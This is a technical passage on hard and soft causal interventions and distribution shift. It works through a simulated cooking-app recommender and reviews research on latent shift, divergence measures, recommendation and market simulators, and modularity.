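Researchers use "hard" and "soft" in different ways. In *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019) list some other names for hard interventions (surgical, ideal, independent or structural) and soft ones (dependent or parametric). They describe a hard intervention as making a new outside variable the target's only direct cause, and a soft one as adding an outside variable to the existing causes. On their account, neither kind is more general than the other.

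In *Implicit Causal Representation Learning via Switchable Mechanisms*, Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Gharaee and colleagues (2024) disagree, treating a hard intervention as the special case of a soft one in which the function becomes a constant.

Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022) define hard and soft interventions more narrowly for linear models in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*. A soft intervention changes the coefficients and keeps the noise, while a hard intervention sets the coefficients to zero and fixes the variable at a value. An additive shift and a random draw with a new variance are therefore neither hard nor soft. Setting $a=0$ and keeping the old noise is technically soft, although exposure then no longer depends on interest.

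It is therefore safer to compare two test sets by their equations than by their labels. Three cases show where the labels stop helping.

Interest has no direct causes in the simulator, so an intervention on it has no dependence to keep or cut. If we add 1 to everyone's interest, it has mean 1 and variance 1. Replacing the old values with new draws that have mean 1 and variance 1 gives the same distribution, so the two test sets are interchangeable. They differ only when we compare the same individuals across runs. The shift moves user A's interest from 1.2 to 2.2, whereas a new draw could give user A any value.

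**A rule that overrides only some users.** Suppose that the app randomises exposure for a fraction $q$ of users, chosen by lot, and treats the rest as before. For each selected user this is a hard intervention. For the population the new factor is

$$\tilde p(x\mid u)=q\,p_0(x)+(1-q)\,p(x\mid u),$$

where $p_0$ is the random draw. It still depends on $u$ unless $q=1$, so the intervention is soft. The observational predictor's error is $1.5+q$, and it stays ahead of the causal predictor until the rule reaches half of the users. A single average over everyone would hide the fact that the model does badly for exactly the people whose feed has changed.

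If the rule applies to teenagers instead, and teenagers differ from others in their interest in cooking, the formula $1.5+q$ no longer holds. Ghassami and colleagues would not count this rule as an intervention on exposure, because they require the cause of the change to be unrelated to the system's own variables. The factor definition still covers the rule, as long as age affects watching only through interest and exposure.

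A price cap is a soft intervention because the price still depends on its causes. A seller's price depends on costs and demand until it reaches the legal maximum, and then stays there however high costs go. The capped sales resemble a hard intervention and the others resemble no intervention, but costs and demand determine which sales reach the cap.

The cooking app can cap exposure too. Let exposure be $\min(U+N_X,\,0)$, so that nobody gets more than the old average. Half of the users hit the cap, and their average interest is 0.56, whereas it would be 0 if the app had set everyone's exposure to 0. A capped exposure is therefore still a clue to interest, but neither predictor accounts for this. Both predict 0 for capped users, who watch 0.56 on average. Over all users, the observational predictor's error is 1.75 and the causal predictor's is still 2.

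### An experiment with both kinds

In 2020, Müller and colleagues trained and tested models under hard and soft interventions. They used one causal graph and predicted each of six variables in turn from the others. The equations took five forms: one linear, three nonlinear with added noise, and one where the noise also multiplied the effect of the causes. Coefficients were 1 or −1. There were 1,365 settings in all.

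Each setting had four environments with 1,024 samples each. The models trained on three of them, one unchanged and two with interventions, and the fourth was the out-of-distribution test. The interventions changed either every variable except the target or only the target's direct causes and effects. There were three types:

- **Hard.** Random draws replaced the variable. Their standard deviation was between 1.5 and 2.5 in training and 4 in the test, and the test also moved their mean by 1.
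- **Soft, additive.** The program added draws of the same kind to the variable and left its equation in place.
- **Soft, noise.** The standard deviation of the variable's own noise became 2 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. In the test it was 1.2 for half of the samples and 3 for the rest.

The new method trained a neural network to do well in its worst training environment. A penalty pushed the network's prediction errors to be independent of the features it used and the environment the data came from. Müller and colleagues compared several versions of the method with an ordinary network that used all the other variables, and with invariant causal prediction, an older linear method that looks for inputs whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. They also trained a network on only the target's true direct causes as a benchmark.

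The table gives median errors in the unseen environment as multiples of the yardstick network's test error, with the 95th percentile in brackets. The row for the new method shows the version that assumes additive noise and selects its input variables.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear (ReLU) | Multiplying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.79 (3.84) | 2.01 (3.62) | 2.08 (5.86) |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0.99 (25.7) | 4.37 (23.49) | 8.94 (33.49) |
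| New method | 1.02 (1.56) | 1.03 (4.32) | 1.46 (4.22) |
| Network given the true causes | 1.06 (1.89) | 1.07 (2.15) | 1.37 (5.1) |

The ordinary network typically had almost twice the error of the reference network, which was given the true causes. The new method nearly matched the reference without being given them. On linear equations, invariant causal prediction had the lowest median error of all, but in one case in twenty its error was more than 25 times the reference error. It tends to leave out a variable when the evidence is uncertain, and omitting a real cause probably leads to large errors when the test set varies that cause so widely. Even the network with the true causes sometimes failed, which Müller and colleagues attribute partly to test values outside the range of the training data.

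The type of intervention seemed "to play a minor role" in how often each method found the true causes. This appears to contradict the calculations for the cooking app, where the results depend entirely on it.

The experiments differ in two ways that explain it. First, both soft types widen or shift a variable without changing any coefficient, so they never reverse or strengthen its dependence on its causes. Second, the graph has no hidden common causes. Müller and colleagues say that their method cannot work if a hidden variable affects both an input and the target while the environment affects that input, as in the cooking app. The best slope for predicting watching from exposure is 1.5 in the original data, 1 under the random draw, 1.4 at $a=2$ and 0.5 at $a=-1$, so there is no stable relation to find. Their penalty would reject even the causal predictor, because its error contains interest,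 which is correlated with exposure in all of these environments except the random draw.

A second experiment in the same paper did reverse a dependence. The task was to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test. This reversal corresponds to changing $a=1$ to $a=-1$. A standard classifier learned to use the colours and failed completely in the test. The new method reached 68.5% accuracy. Classifiers based on shape could reach at most 75%, because some labels were deliberately wrong.

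### What later work added

In the 2020 experiment, two thirds of the training data came from interventions, a far larger share than real logs usually contain. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* examines the case where interventional data are scarce, using a small classification task. A hidden yes/no variable A determines another, B, and both determine the position of a point on a plane. The test data come from a hard intervention that sets B by coin toss. Of the 40,000 training points, 400 came from this intervention.

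Those 400 points barely helped. A standard network identified A correctly 99.97% of the time on observational data but 58.56% of the time after the intervention. Always answering "yes" would have done slightly better, since A is "yes" in 60% of cases. Giving the interventional points equal weight in training raised accuracy after the intervention to 68.65% but lowered it on observational data to 93.24%. A point's position is enough to identify A perfectly in both conditions, but the network had learned the easier pattern, B, and a little contrary evidence did not change that.

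Turkoglu and colleagues found that how easily a soft intervention can be detected depends heavily on its form. Their method tries to identify which variable was intervened on, with a maximum score of 1. With normally distributed noise, it scored 1.000 for additive shifts and for changes of noise scale, but 0.264 when the intervention reversed the sign of the function that links a variable to its causes. They explain that sign reversal moves the data much less.

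The cooking app has the same problem. At $a=-1$, exposure has a variance of 2, as in training, so a company that monitored only the model's inputs would see nothing unusual while the observational predictor's error rose from 1.5 to 3.5. Anyone who recorded outcomes would notice the change, because the variance of watching falls from 6 to 2. The size of a visible shift is a poor guide to how much it will increase a model's error. A test set made only of shifts and noise changes therefore leaves out a damaging kind of intervention that is also hard to see.

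Parulekar and colleagues study test interventions that are unlike the training ones. In one of their examples, a variable influences another along two paths whose effects cancel exactly in every training environment. A model that relies on the cancellation looks stable however many such environments it sees, but fails when a test intervention breaks the cancellation. They also give a guarantee that holds with high probability when training and test interventions come from the same random source. A researcher can easily meet this condition in a simulator, but nothing ensures that a platform's next redesign will come from the same source as its earlier changes.

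All of these tests assume that someone knows which equation to change. In *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling*, Schneider, Lorch and colleagues (2025) tried to learn this from data. Their model takes a description of a disturbance, such as the dose of a drug, and infers which variables the disturbance acts on and how. In synthetic tests, it predicted the effects of unseen disturbances about as well as models with no causal structure, though its causal structure gave a better account of what had changed. On measurements of real cells, it predicted the effects of new drug doses more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

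### What each intervention can stand for

A forced default is a hard intervention that sets a variable to a constant, and a randomised feed is one that sets it to a random draw. The test by Felekis and colleagues is also of the random kind, since they assigned their extra video feature uniformly at random. Re-tuning a ranking system normally changes coefficients. A site-wide promotion of cooking videos is close to an additive shift, and a ranking system that experiments more with what it shows changes the noise scale.

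In a simulator, each of these interventions takes one line of code, even those nobody could carry out in practice. An app can set how many videos people see but not how long they watch, so a hard intervention on watch time would be a strange test of an engagement model. Ghassami and colleagues make the same point with a medical example. A study can often assign people an amount of alcohol, but it can't remove every other cause of their blood pressure, only nudge one of them.

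Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues consider soft interventions more realistic, since hard ones require a fully controlled environment. Ghassami and colleagues say that soft ones are often harder to carry out, because it is difficult to disturb a variable without accidentally cutting off some of its causes. These views are compatible, because an experimenter may struggle to produce a clean soft intervention, but changes that nobody designed as experiments will mostly preserve some of the variable's dependence on its causes. A platform has unusually complete control over its own feed, so it can carry out both kinds.

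In the cooking example, the company has announced a random feed, so the random hard intervention is the right test for the researcher's model. The causal predictor does better on it, at 2 against 2.5. If the company instead halved the weight of interest in its ranking, the right test would be $a=0.5$, and the observational predictor would do better, at 1.81 against 2. Companies seldom publish such weights. A researcher who knows only that personalisation will get weaker can run the simulator for a series of values from $a=1$ down to $a=0$ and report where the ranking of the two models reverses, which here is at about $a=0.27$.

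## From a latent parameter to a distribution shift

So far, every change to the cooking app has been to the exposure equation, which the company controls. But users can change too. Suppose a baking contest on television makes everyone more interested in cooking. In the simulator, the only parameter that changes is mean interest, which rises from 0 to 2. The dataset has no column for interest, so the change appears in a model's data only through exposure and watching.

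Exposure follows interest one for one, so its mean also rises to 2, and its variance stays at 2. Mean watching rises to 4, half of it directly from interest and half through the extra exposure. The relation between exposure and watching changes as well. Write $\mu$ for mean interest. Given someone's exposure, the best guess at their interest is now

$$E[U\mid X]=\mu+\tfrac12(X-\mu)=\tfrac12X+\tfrac12\mu,$$

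so the best prediction of watching is

$$E[Y\mid X]=1.5X+\tfrac12\mu.$$

At $\mu=2$ this is $1.5X+1$. Before the contest, people with an exposure of 0 were typical, and their interest averaged 0. Now an exposure of 0 is 2 below the mean. On average half of that gap is chance, so these people's interest averages 1, and they watch on average one unit more than the old rule predicts.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

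A model that predicts watching from exposure depends on how often each level of exposure occurs, $p(x)$, and on how much people at that level watch, $p(y\mid x)$. In a *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not. In a *conditional shift*, which many papers call concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes. The baking contest changes both distributions, even though the equation for watching stays the same.

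The causal graph determines which kinds of shift are possible, and *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) works through the cases. If the hidden variable affects only the inputs, and the inputs affect the outcome, a change in the hidden variable is a pure covariate shift. If it affects the outcome, and the outcome affects the inputs, the result is a *label shift*, in which outcomes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. If the hidden variable affects both inputs and outcome, as interest does, all of these distributions can change together. The distribution of inputs and outcome *given the hidden variable* remains stable, but using it requires data that record the hidden variable.

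*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stability to define *latent shift*, in which the distribution of the hidden variable differs between training and test, but everything that depends on that variable still does so in the same way.

The observational predictor, $1.5X$, is now too low by 1 on average at every exposure, so its mean squared error rises from 1.5 to $1.5+1^2=2.5$. The causal predictor, $X$, has the error $U+N_Y$, which now has mean 2 and variance 2, so its mean squared error rises from 2 to $2+2^2=6$. The causal predictor's error grows more because it leaves out the whole rise in interest, half of which the observational predictor captures through exposure.

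### Measuring the shift

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a test distribution $P'$ and a training distribution $P$ it is

$$D(P'\,\|\,P)=\sum_x p'(x)\log\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. It is the average, over cases from the test distribution, of the log of how much more probable each case has become. It is zero only if the distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance.

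The divergence of a pair of variables splits exactly into a part for the inputs and a part for the outcome given the inputs:

$$D\big(P'(X,Y)\,\|\,P(X,Y)\big)=D\big(P'(X)\,\|\,P(X)\big)+D\big(P'(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X)\big).$$

The last term averages the divergence at each exposure over the exposures in the test data. For the baking contest the numbers are:

| Quantity | Divergence | At $\mu=2$ |
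|---|---|---|
| Interest (latent) | $\mu^2/2$ | 2 |
| Exposure | $\mu^2/4$ | 1 |
| Watching given exposure | $\mu^2/12$ | 0.33 |
| Exposure and watching together | $\mu^2/3$ | 1.33 |

The 2-nat shift in interest shrinks to 1.33 nats in the data because exposure and watching reflect interest only noisily. *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) proves that, in general, if a cause's distribution changes and the mechanism from cause to effect stays fixed, the effect's distribution can't shift more than the cause's.

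The split into 1 and 0.33 depends on the order of the variables. If we start with watching instead, watching accounts for all 1.33 nats and exposure given watching for none. An analyst who took that split at face value would diagnose a pure label shift, although watching has no effect on exposure in this simulator. (The exact zero is a coincidence of the coefficients.)

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) recommends splitting the divergence along the causal graph, with one term for each variable's distribution given its direct causes. Each term is zero unless that variable's own mechanism changed. For the baking contest, the interest term would be 2 nats and the other two terms would be zero, which is the correct diagnosis. But the calculation needs an interest column, which ordinary logs don't have.

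### The same inputs from a different cause

Now leave interest alone and let the app add 2 to everyone's exposure. With the same seed as before, the three users come out as follows, exposure first and then watching:

| User | Unchanged | Mean interest raised by 2 | Exposure raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 2.3 | 2.8, 6.3 | 2.8, 4.3 |
| B | 0.8, 0.1 | 2.8, 4.1 | 2.8, 2.1 |
| C | −1.6, −2.1 | 0.4, 1.9 | 0.4, −0.1 |

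Each user gets exactly the same exposure under both interventions, so no test on the inputs could distinguish the two, however much data it used.

The divergences are also the same, at 2 nats in the full simulator, 1 in exposure and 0.33 in watching given exposure. Only the direction of the conditional shift differs. The best prediction is now $1.5X-1$, because part of a person's high exposure comes from the promotion and doesn't indicate interest. The observational predictor is now too high by 1 instead of too low by 1, and again scores 2.5. The causal predictor scores 2, as it did in training.

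The changes can also occur together. In each row below, exposure has mean 2 and variance 2.

| Interest raised by | Exposure raised directly by | Best prediction | Error of $1.5X$ | Error of $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $1.5X+1$ | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | $1.5X-1$ | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | $1.5X$ | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | $1.5X+2$ | 5.5 | 11 |

When interest and the promotion each contribute 1, their effects on the conditional cancel, leaving a pure covariate shift, and the observational predictor does as well as in training. When interest rises by 3 and the app cuts exposure by 1, the inputs are the same but the error is 5.5. Larger opposing changes would make the error arbitrarily large without changing the inputs.

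So a causal predictor is protected against changes to the equation for its input, but not against changes in the hidden cause of the outcome. The guarantees of Christiansen and colleagues have the same limit, because their framework excludes interventions on the hidden variable and on the outcome's equation.

Many benchmarks are designed so that this difficulty doesn't arise. *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference* (de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans, 2024) simulates data in which the background variables and the treatment have different distributions in training and test, but the outcome depends on them in the same way and there are no hidden common causes. A model that passes such a test can still fail after the baking contest.

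Reweighting, a common remedy for covariate shift, gives more weight to training records that resemble the new inputs. It does not help with the cooking app, because the best prediction in the old data is $1.5X$ at every exposure, and no choice of weights will produce the missing 1. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, study a related method that resamples old data to imitate a new distribution. They note that if the assumed shift is wrong, the guarantees hold for the assumed distribution, not the real one.

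*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) describes a more cautious proposal by Ai and Ren. They reweight for the covariate part of the shift and adjust the confidence level of the predictions for the worst conditional shift they want to guard against. Someone still has to decide how large that conditional shift could be, and the table shows that the inputs give no information about this.

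A few records of watching after the change would show which case holds here, since mean watching is 4 in one and 2 in the other, while the observational predictor predicts 3. The slope of 1.5 is still right in both cases, so correcting the intercept brings the error back to 1.5.

A *proxy*, a recorded variable that depends on the hidden one, can help even without outcome data. Suppose the app also logs recipe searches, $W:=U+N_W$, where the noise has variance 1. Searches and exposure both rise by 2 on average after the baking contest, but only exposure rises after the promotion. The researcher can therefore work out which equation changed and correct the prediction before anyone has measured watching. Even without that correction, a model trained on exposure and searches together has a mean squared error of 1.33 in training and 1.78 after either change, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 for a model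 trained on exposure alone. These results assume that the search equation stayed the same.

Real proxies are cruder. Rahiminasab and colleagues give the example of an inspector who rates drone manufacturers but can't tell some levels of quality apart. Earlier methods needed a proxy that distinguishes every value of the hidden variable, but Rahiminasab and colleagues prove that a coarser one is enough if the training data come from several environments that mix the distinguishable groups in sufficiently different proportions and some technical conditions hold. Their method also chooses which proxy measurements to pay for, and it had lower errors than earlier methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

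### Why a larger change is not always a harder test

How far a parameter moved is an unreliable basis for labelling test sets "mild" or "severe", partly because the distance depends on the parameter's units. If we measured interest on a scale with twice as many points and halved its coefficients, the baking contest would raise mean interest by 4 instead of 2 but produce exactly the same data.

The divergence doesn't depend on units, but it doesn't measure difficulty. We compare three versions of the simulator that differ only in the variance of $N_X$, the random part of exposure. In each one, we train a new observational predictor and then raise mean interest by 2.

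| Variance of $N_X$ | Shift in exposure (nats) | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.14 |

The latent change is 2 nats in every case. When noise is low, exposure tracks interest closely, so the rise is clear in the inputs and the model adjusts for nearly all of it. When noise is high, the inputs barely seem to change, and the error nearly triples.

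Another latent parameter is how strongly interest affects watching. If each unit of interest adds 2 units of watching instead of 1, the inputs don't change and the whole shift is conditional. The joint distribution of exposure and watching shifts by 0.32 nats, about a quarter of the figure for the baking contest, but the observational predictor's error rises further, to 3.5.

At the other extreme, setting everyone's exposure to exactly 0 makes the divergence infinite, because the training distribution assigns zero probability to any single value. Yet both predictors score only 2, as the previous section showed. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) makes the related point that the terms for deliberately changed mechanisms can grow without limit and inflate the total.

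Reporting the error as a function of the parameter is more informative than reporting it for a single test set. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) defines a family of test distributions indexed by $\delta$, where $\delta=0$ is the training distribution and other values change chosen conditional distributions. If the index is mean interest, $\mu$, the observational predictor's error is $1.5+0.25\mu^2$ and the causal predictor's is $2+\mu^2$. The causal predictor is therefore worse at every value of $\mu$, which we could not conclude from a single test set.

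### When test inputs leave the training range

A large shift can also bring inputs unlike any in the training data. Exposure is normally distributed in the simulator, so it can take any value, but a training set of 10,000 users will rarely contain values much beyond 5.5 in either direction. After the baking contest, fewer than 1% of users exceed 5.5. If mean interest rose by 6 instead, about 64% would exceed it.

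Reweighting fails quickly here as the shift grows. Thams and colleagues warn that the weights become unreliable where the test distribution puts far more probability than the training distribution. 10,000 reweighted records carry about as much information as 1,350 ordinary ones when mean exposure moves by 2, and only about as much as three when it moves by 4.

The cooking simulator hides the more serious problem because its relationships are straight lines. Suppose instead that exposure has no further effect above a level of 4, perhaps because people have no more time in the evening. Only about 23 in 10,000 training users are above that level, so a straight line fits the data nearly as well as the true curve. If the app then sets someone's exposure to 10, the line predicts that exposure adds 10 units of watching, when it actually adds 4.

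Christiansen and colleagues work out when a model can be guaranteed to do about as well as possible in the worst case, using training data alone. While test inputs stay inside the training range, they require:

- **A known effect.** The training data must pin down the effect of the inputs within the range. The cooking data don't, since the rival simulator from the second section fits them equally well. An *instrument*, a recorded variable that influences watching only by changing exposure, can supply the missing information.
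- **Restricted interventions.** Either every intervention leaves the hidden variable's influence on the inputs as it was, or at least one removes it completely.

Outside the training range, Christiansen and colleagues also restrict the shape of the effect so that any two candidate functions that agree inside the range must agree everywhere. Straight lines satisfy this condition, as do smooth curves assumed to continue as straight lines beyond the data. NILE, the estimator Christiansen and colleagues propose, assumes such curves.

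Without such an assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. If the effect could be any continuous function, for every predictor there is a world that matches the training data perfectly but in which the predictor's worst error exceeds the best achievable error by as much as we like. More training data of the same kind can't help, because these possible worlds differ only where there are no such data.

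One compromise is to limit the steepness of the effect to at most $K$. Let $\delta$ be the greatest distance of a test input from the training range. Two functions that agree at the edge of the range can then differ by at most $2K\delta$ at that distance. If all the interventions remove the hidden influence, the worst error is therefore within $4K^2\delta^2$ of the best possible. With $K=1$, this bound is 1 when test inputs lie up to half a unit outside the training range and 16 when they lie up to two units outside it.

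These conditions do not involve divergence, so if they hold, a model can generalise to test distributions arbitrarily far from the training distribution. The simulations of de Vassimon Manela and colleagues also allow some extrapolation, since the test range must contain the training range and can be wider.

### A rise in income

*Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulator in which shoppers become richer. It has 1,000 users and 1,000 items, which are either shoes or phones. Each user has an income and ten hidden traits. Each item has a type, a brand, a high or low price and two hidden features. Income and the hidden traits determine the user's preferences, such as a taste for expensive items. How well an item matches those preferences determines the probability that the user clicks on it.

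In the training data, income has mean −1 and variance 1. For the test, the program redraws everyone's income with mean 1, keeps their hidden traits and the items, and generates new clicks. Measured on income alone, the shift is 2 nats, the same as in the baking contest.

Two of the baselines, FM and NFM, take income as an input and receive the new value at test time. MultiVAE and MacridVAE work from past clicks, so income is latent for them. The new method, COR, uses both income and past clicks. The scores are recall at 20, the share of a user's held-back clicks that appear among the model's top 20 recommendations. Random choice would score about 0.02.

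| Model | Uses income | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM | yes | 0.367 | 0.107 |
| NFM | yes | 0.363 | 0.076 |
| MultiVAE | no | 0.369 | 0.041 |
| MacridVAE | no | 0.357 | 0.039 |
| COR | yes | 0.363 | 0.144 |

These models would have been hard to choose between before the change, but after it the best model scores nearly four times as high as the worst.

Knowing the new income doesn't fully solve the problem, because the click history still reflects the old one. A history of cheap purchases used to come with a low income and now often comes with a high one. COR therefore uses the history only to estimate preferences that income doesn't affect. It estimates the others, such as the taste for expensive items, from the new income as though the user had no history. Without this step, its score fell from 0.144 to 0.076, below FM's.

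Among 477 poor users whose income had risen sharply, the share of clicked items that were expensive rose from 22% to 77%. The share of expensive items in MacridVAE's recommendations stayed at 12%, while FM's rose from 11% to 47% and COR's from 10% to 81%.

For this dataset, however, Wang and colleagues gave COR the simulator's own causal graph, which specifies the preferences that income affects. No real shop would have this information, and it accounted for most of COR's lead in recall. Without the graph, COR still beat every baseline, as they stress, but its recall was 0.111, barely ahead of FM's 0.107.

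Two real datasets had no such graph. In data from Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform, the feature that changed was weekend spending relative to weekday spending. In data from the review site Yelp, it was users' home state. Recall at 50 on Yelp fell from 0.154 to 0.142 for COR, from 0.123 to 0.096 for FM, and from 0.140 to 0.037 for MultiVAE. On Meituan, every model lost more than two thirds of its score, and COR again did best, at 0.037 against 0.024 for the next model.

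Wang and colleagues left changes in hidden user traits to future work. A follow-up by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) addresses such changes, for example a pregnancy the shop doesn't know about. It divides each user's history into periods and infers the hidden factors for each period from that period's clicks. By default, it then predicts the next period from the latest estimated preferences, which works only if they change little. It would miss the effect of a sudden event like the baking contest until new clicks arrived.

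### Shocks in a simulated market

In financial markets, an obvious latent variable is what an asset is really worth. In ABIDES, an open market simulator, this value is the *fundamental*. Some of the simulated traders observe the fundamental with noise, and buy or sell when the price looks wrong. Others follow trends, trade at random or offer both to buy and to sell. Their orders accumulate in a *limit order book*, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. A forecasting model is given the order book but never the fundamental. *Synthetic Data Applications in Finance* (Potluru, Borrajo and colleagues, 2024) explains that banks use such simulators for stress scenarios because a random process for the price alone can't represent how traders react to one another.

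Cao, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *DSLOB*, used ABIDES to test three forecasting models. They simulated 365 trading days with 161 traders, 100 of whom traded on the fundamental. Half of the days were normal. On a quarter of the days, a shock moved the observed fundamental, whose mean is 100,000, up or down by about 200 between one and two hours after the market opened. On the remaining quarter, the shock was about 400. They trained the models on normal days to predict the price from the last 100 states of the order book, where the price is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. They scored the predictions by root mean squared error.

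| Model | No shock | Small shock | Large shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRNN | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transformer | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| DeepLOB | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.25 |

DeepLOB, a network designed for order books, was the best model in calm markets and by far the worst after a large shock. The performance of AdaRNN, which was designed to cope with changing distributions, hardly changed. Cao and colleagues count this in its favour, but AdaRNN may have been stable because it had learned very little. If the prices were standardised to a variance of 1, as seems likely from the numbers, a model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

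The shocks also show that a parameter change is hard to judge from its size alone. The small shock, 200, is only 0.2% of the asset's value, but it is nearly 300 times the fundamental's usual deviation from its mean, which is about 0.7 by the paper's own formula and settings. The large shock is twice the size of the small one, but it also has a wider spread, takes longer to fade, and brings a bigger and longer-lasting rush of traders. The experiment therefore can't show how much of DeepLOB's extra error came from the size of the jump.

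Cao and colleagues define the shift as a pure covariate shift, in which the order books change but the price that follows a given order book doesn't. The simulator doesn't guarantee this. The fundamental influences both the order book and later prices, just as interest influences both exposure and watching, and the shock also makes informed traders arrive three or four times as fast. The same order book could well lead to a different price when many more informed traders are about to trade. Measuring how the price that follows a given order book changes would have been worthwhile, because a method that corrects only for unusual inputs can't correct for that change.

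### Newer results on hidden shifts

All the models in those two experiments date from 2022 or earlier. In 2025, Reddy and colleagues tested what happens when the mean of a hidden variable differs between several training environments. In their simulation, the outcome rises with the input within each environment, but a linear model trained on the pooled data had a negative slope. Three methods designed for robustness gave similar results.

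Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as the mean, recovered the correct direction. For example, if the cooking app's environments differ only in mean interest, mean exposure $m$ equals mean interest, and the best prediction in every environment is $1.5X+0.5m$. A model that receives $m$ can learn this and will predict as well as possible in the baking contest, with an error of 1.5. But if the next shift is the app's promotion, the right correction is $-0.5m$. The model then adds 1 where it should subtract 1, and its error is 5.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain observational predictor. The summary statistics help only if future shifts come from the same mechanism as past ones.

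Reddy and colleagues also measured shifts in eight real tabular datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps. They found changes in the distributions of the inputs, the outcome, and each given the other, and took this as a sign of hidden common causes. Several separate changes could produce the same pattern, which weakens the evidence. Their estimates of the conditional shift are also hard to believe. Their measure can't exceed 1 bit for a yes/no outcome, but they report values of around 2 for seven of the eight datasets.

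Their accuracy results don't depend on those estimates. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, averaged 85.2% on familiar data and 77.0% on shifted data when it used every available column. When it used only columns that are clearly causes of the outcome, it averaged 81.2% and 69.9%, so it was less accurate on both and lost more accuracy under the shift. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for relations that are stable across environments, averaged 64.9% on the shifted data with all columns. These averages come from random settings rather than tuned ones. The causal predictor also did worse in the baking contest.

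## Interventions that change more than intended

Every calculation so far has relied on *modularity*, the assumption that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged. This holds in the cooking simulator, where a random feed changes one line of code. It may fail in the real app, because people who know that the videos were picked at random may watch differently.

The exact condition, given in *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), is that each variable's distribution $p(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$ stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. For the cooking app, this means that $p(u)$ and $p(y\mid x,u)$ must be the same under every rule for exposure. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) uses a garden hose as an everyday example. Turning it on wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it.

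A hand-written simulator satisfies modularity by construction, because each variable has its own function and editing one function leaves the others unchanged. This is a property of the program and not evidence about people. Beretta (2026) explains in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that the modularity assumption allows a model to apply what it learned to a changed situation, because only the changed mechanism needs attention. Many of the assumptions behind such causal reasoning cannot be tested directly.

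Some tests need only part of the assumption that an intervention changes nothing but its target. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) assumes only that no environment changes the outcome's equation or noise. This is enough when the predictor's inputs include all of the outcome's direct causes. When interest is hidden, its distribution must also stay the same, as the baking contest showed.

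Modularity can also fail because of how the variables are defined. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) discusses the exact shade of an object and its broader colour, which a painter can't always change separately. App logs have similar columns. If one column counts cooking videos shown and another counts all videos shown, a simulator that sets the first to fifty and leaves the second at thirty produces impossible records. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) quotes a criterion from the philosopher James Woodward that rules out such pairs. Under this criterion, two equations stand for distinct mechanisms only if someone could, in principle, change either without changing the other.

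### People respond to the rule itself

One reason to watch a recommended video is that the app picked it for you. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the effect of exposure depends on this, and let $a$ be the weight of interest in the exposure equation, as before. The equation for watching becomes

$$Y := (1-\lambda+\lambda a)\,X+U+N_Y.$$

In normal operation $a=1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $\lambda$ is, and $\lambda$ can't be inferred from the ordinary logs.

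Now the company halves the weight of interest, so $a=0.5$. In the modular simulator, where $\lambda=0$, the observational predictor has an error of 1.81 and the causal predictor an error of 2, as before. With $\lambda=0.5$, the errors are 1.95 and 1.83, so the causal predictor has the lower error. The ranking reverses at $\lambda=0.3$. Under a fully random feed with variance 2, the causal predictor has the lower error in both simulators, but raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 increases its error from 2 to 2.5 and the observational predictor's from 2.5 to 4.

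In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to economic data may fail when policy changes, because regularities in the data partly reflect how people have adapted to the current policy. This general objection is called the *Lucas critique*. The usual response is to model things that policy supposedly doesn't change, such as tastes and technology, and derive behaviour from them.

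*Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models simulate whole economies. In these models, households and firms plan ahead, random shocks hit them, and prices adjust until supply meets demand. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) introduces DSGE-Gym, a benchmark built from eight such models to test whether neural networks trained under one policy can predict the economy under another.

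One of the paper's propositions splits the economy's law of motion in two. Write $s$ for the state of the economy, $\varepsilon$ for the shocks, $\theta$ for the tastes and technology, and $\pi_\psi$ for the policy rule with settings $\psi$. Then

$$s_{t+1}=G\big(s_t,\ \pi_\psi(s_t),\ \varepsilon_{t+1};\ \theta\big).$$

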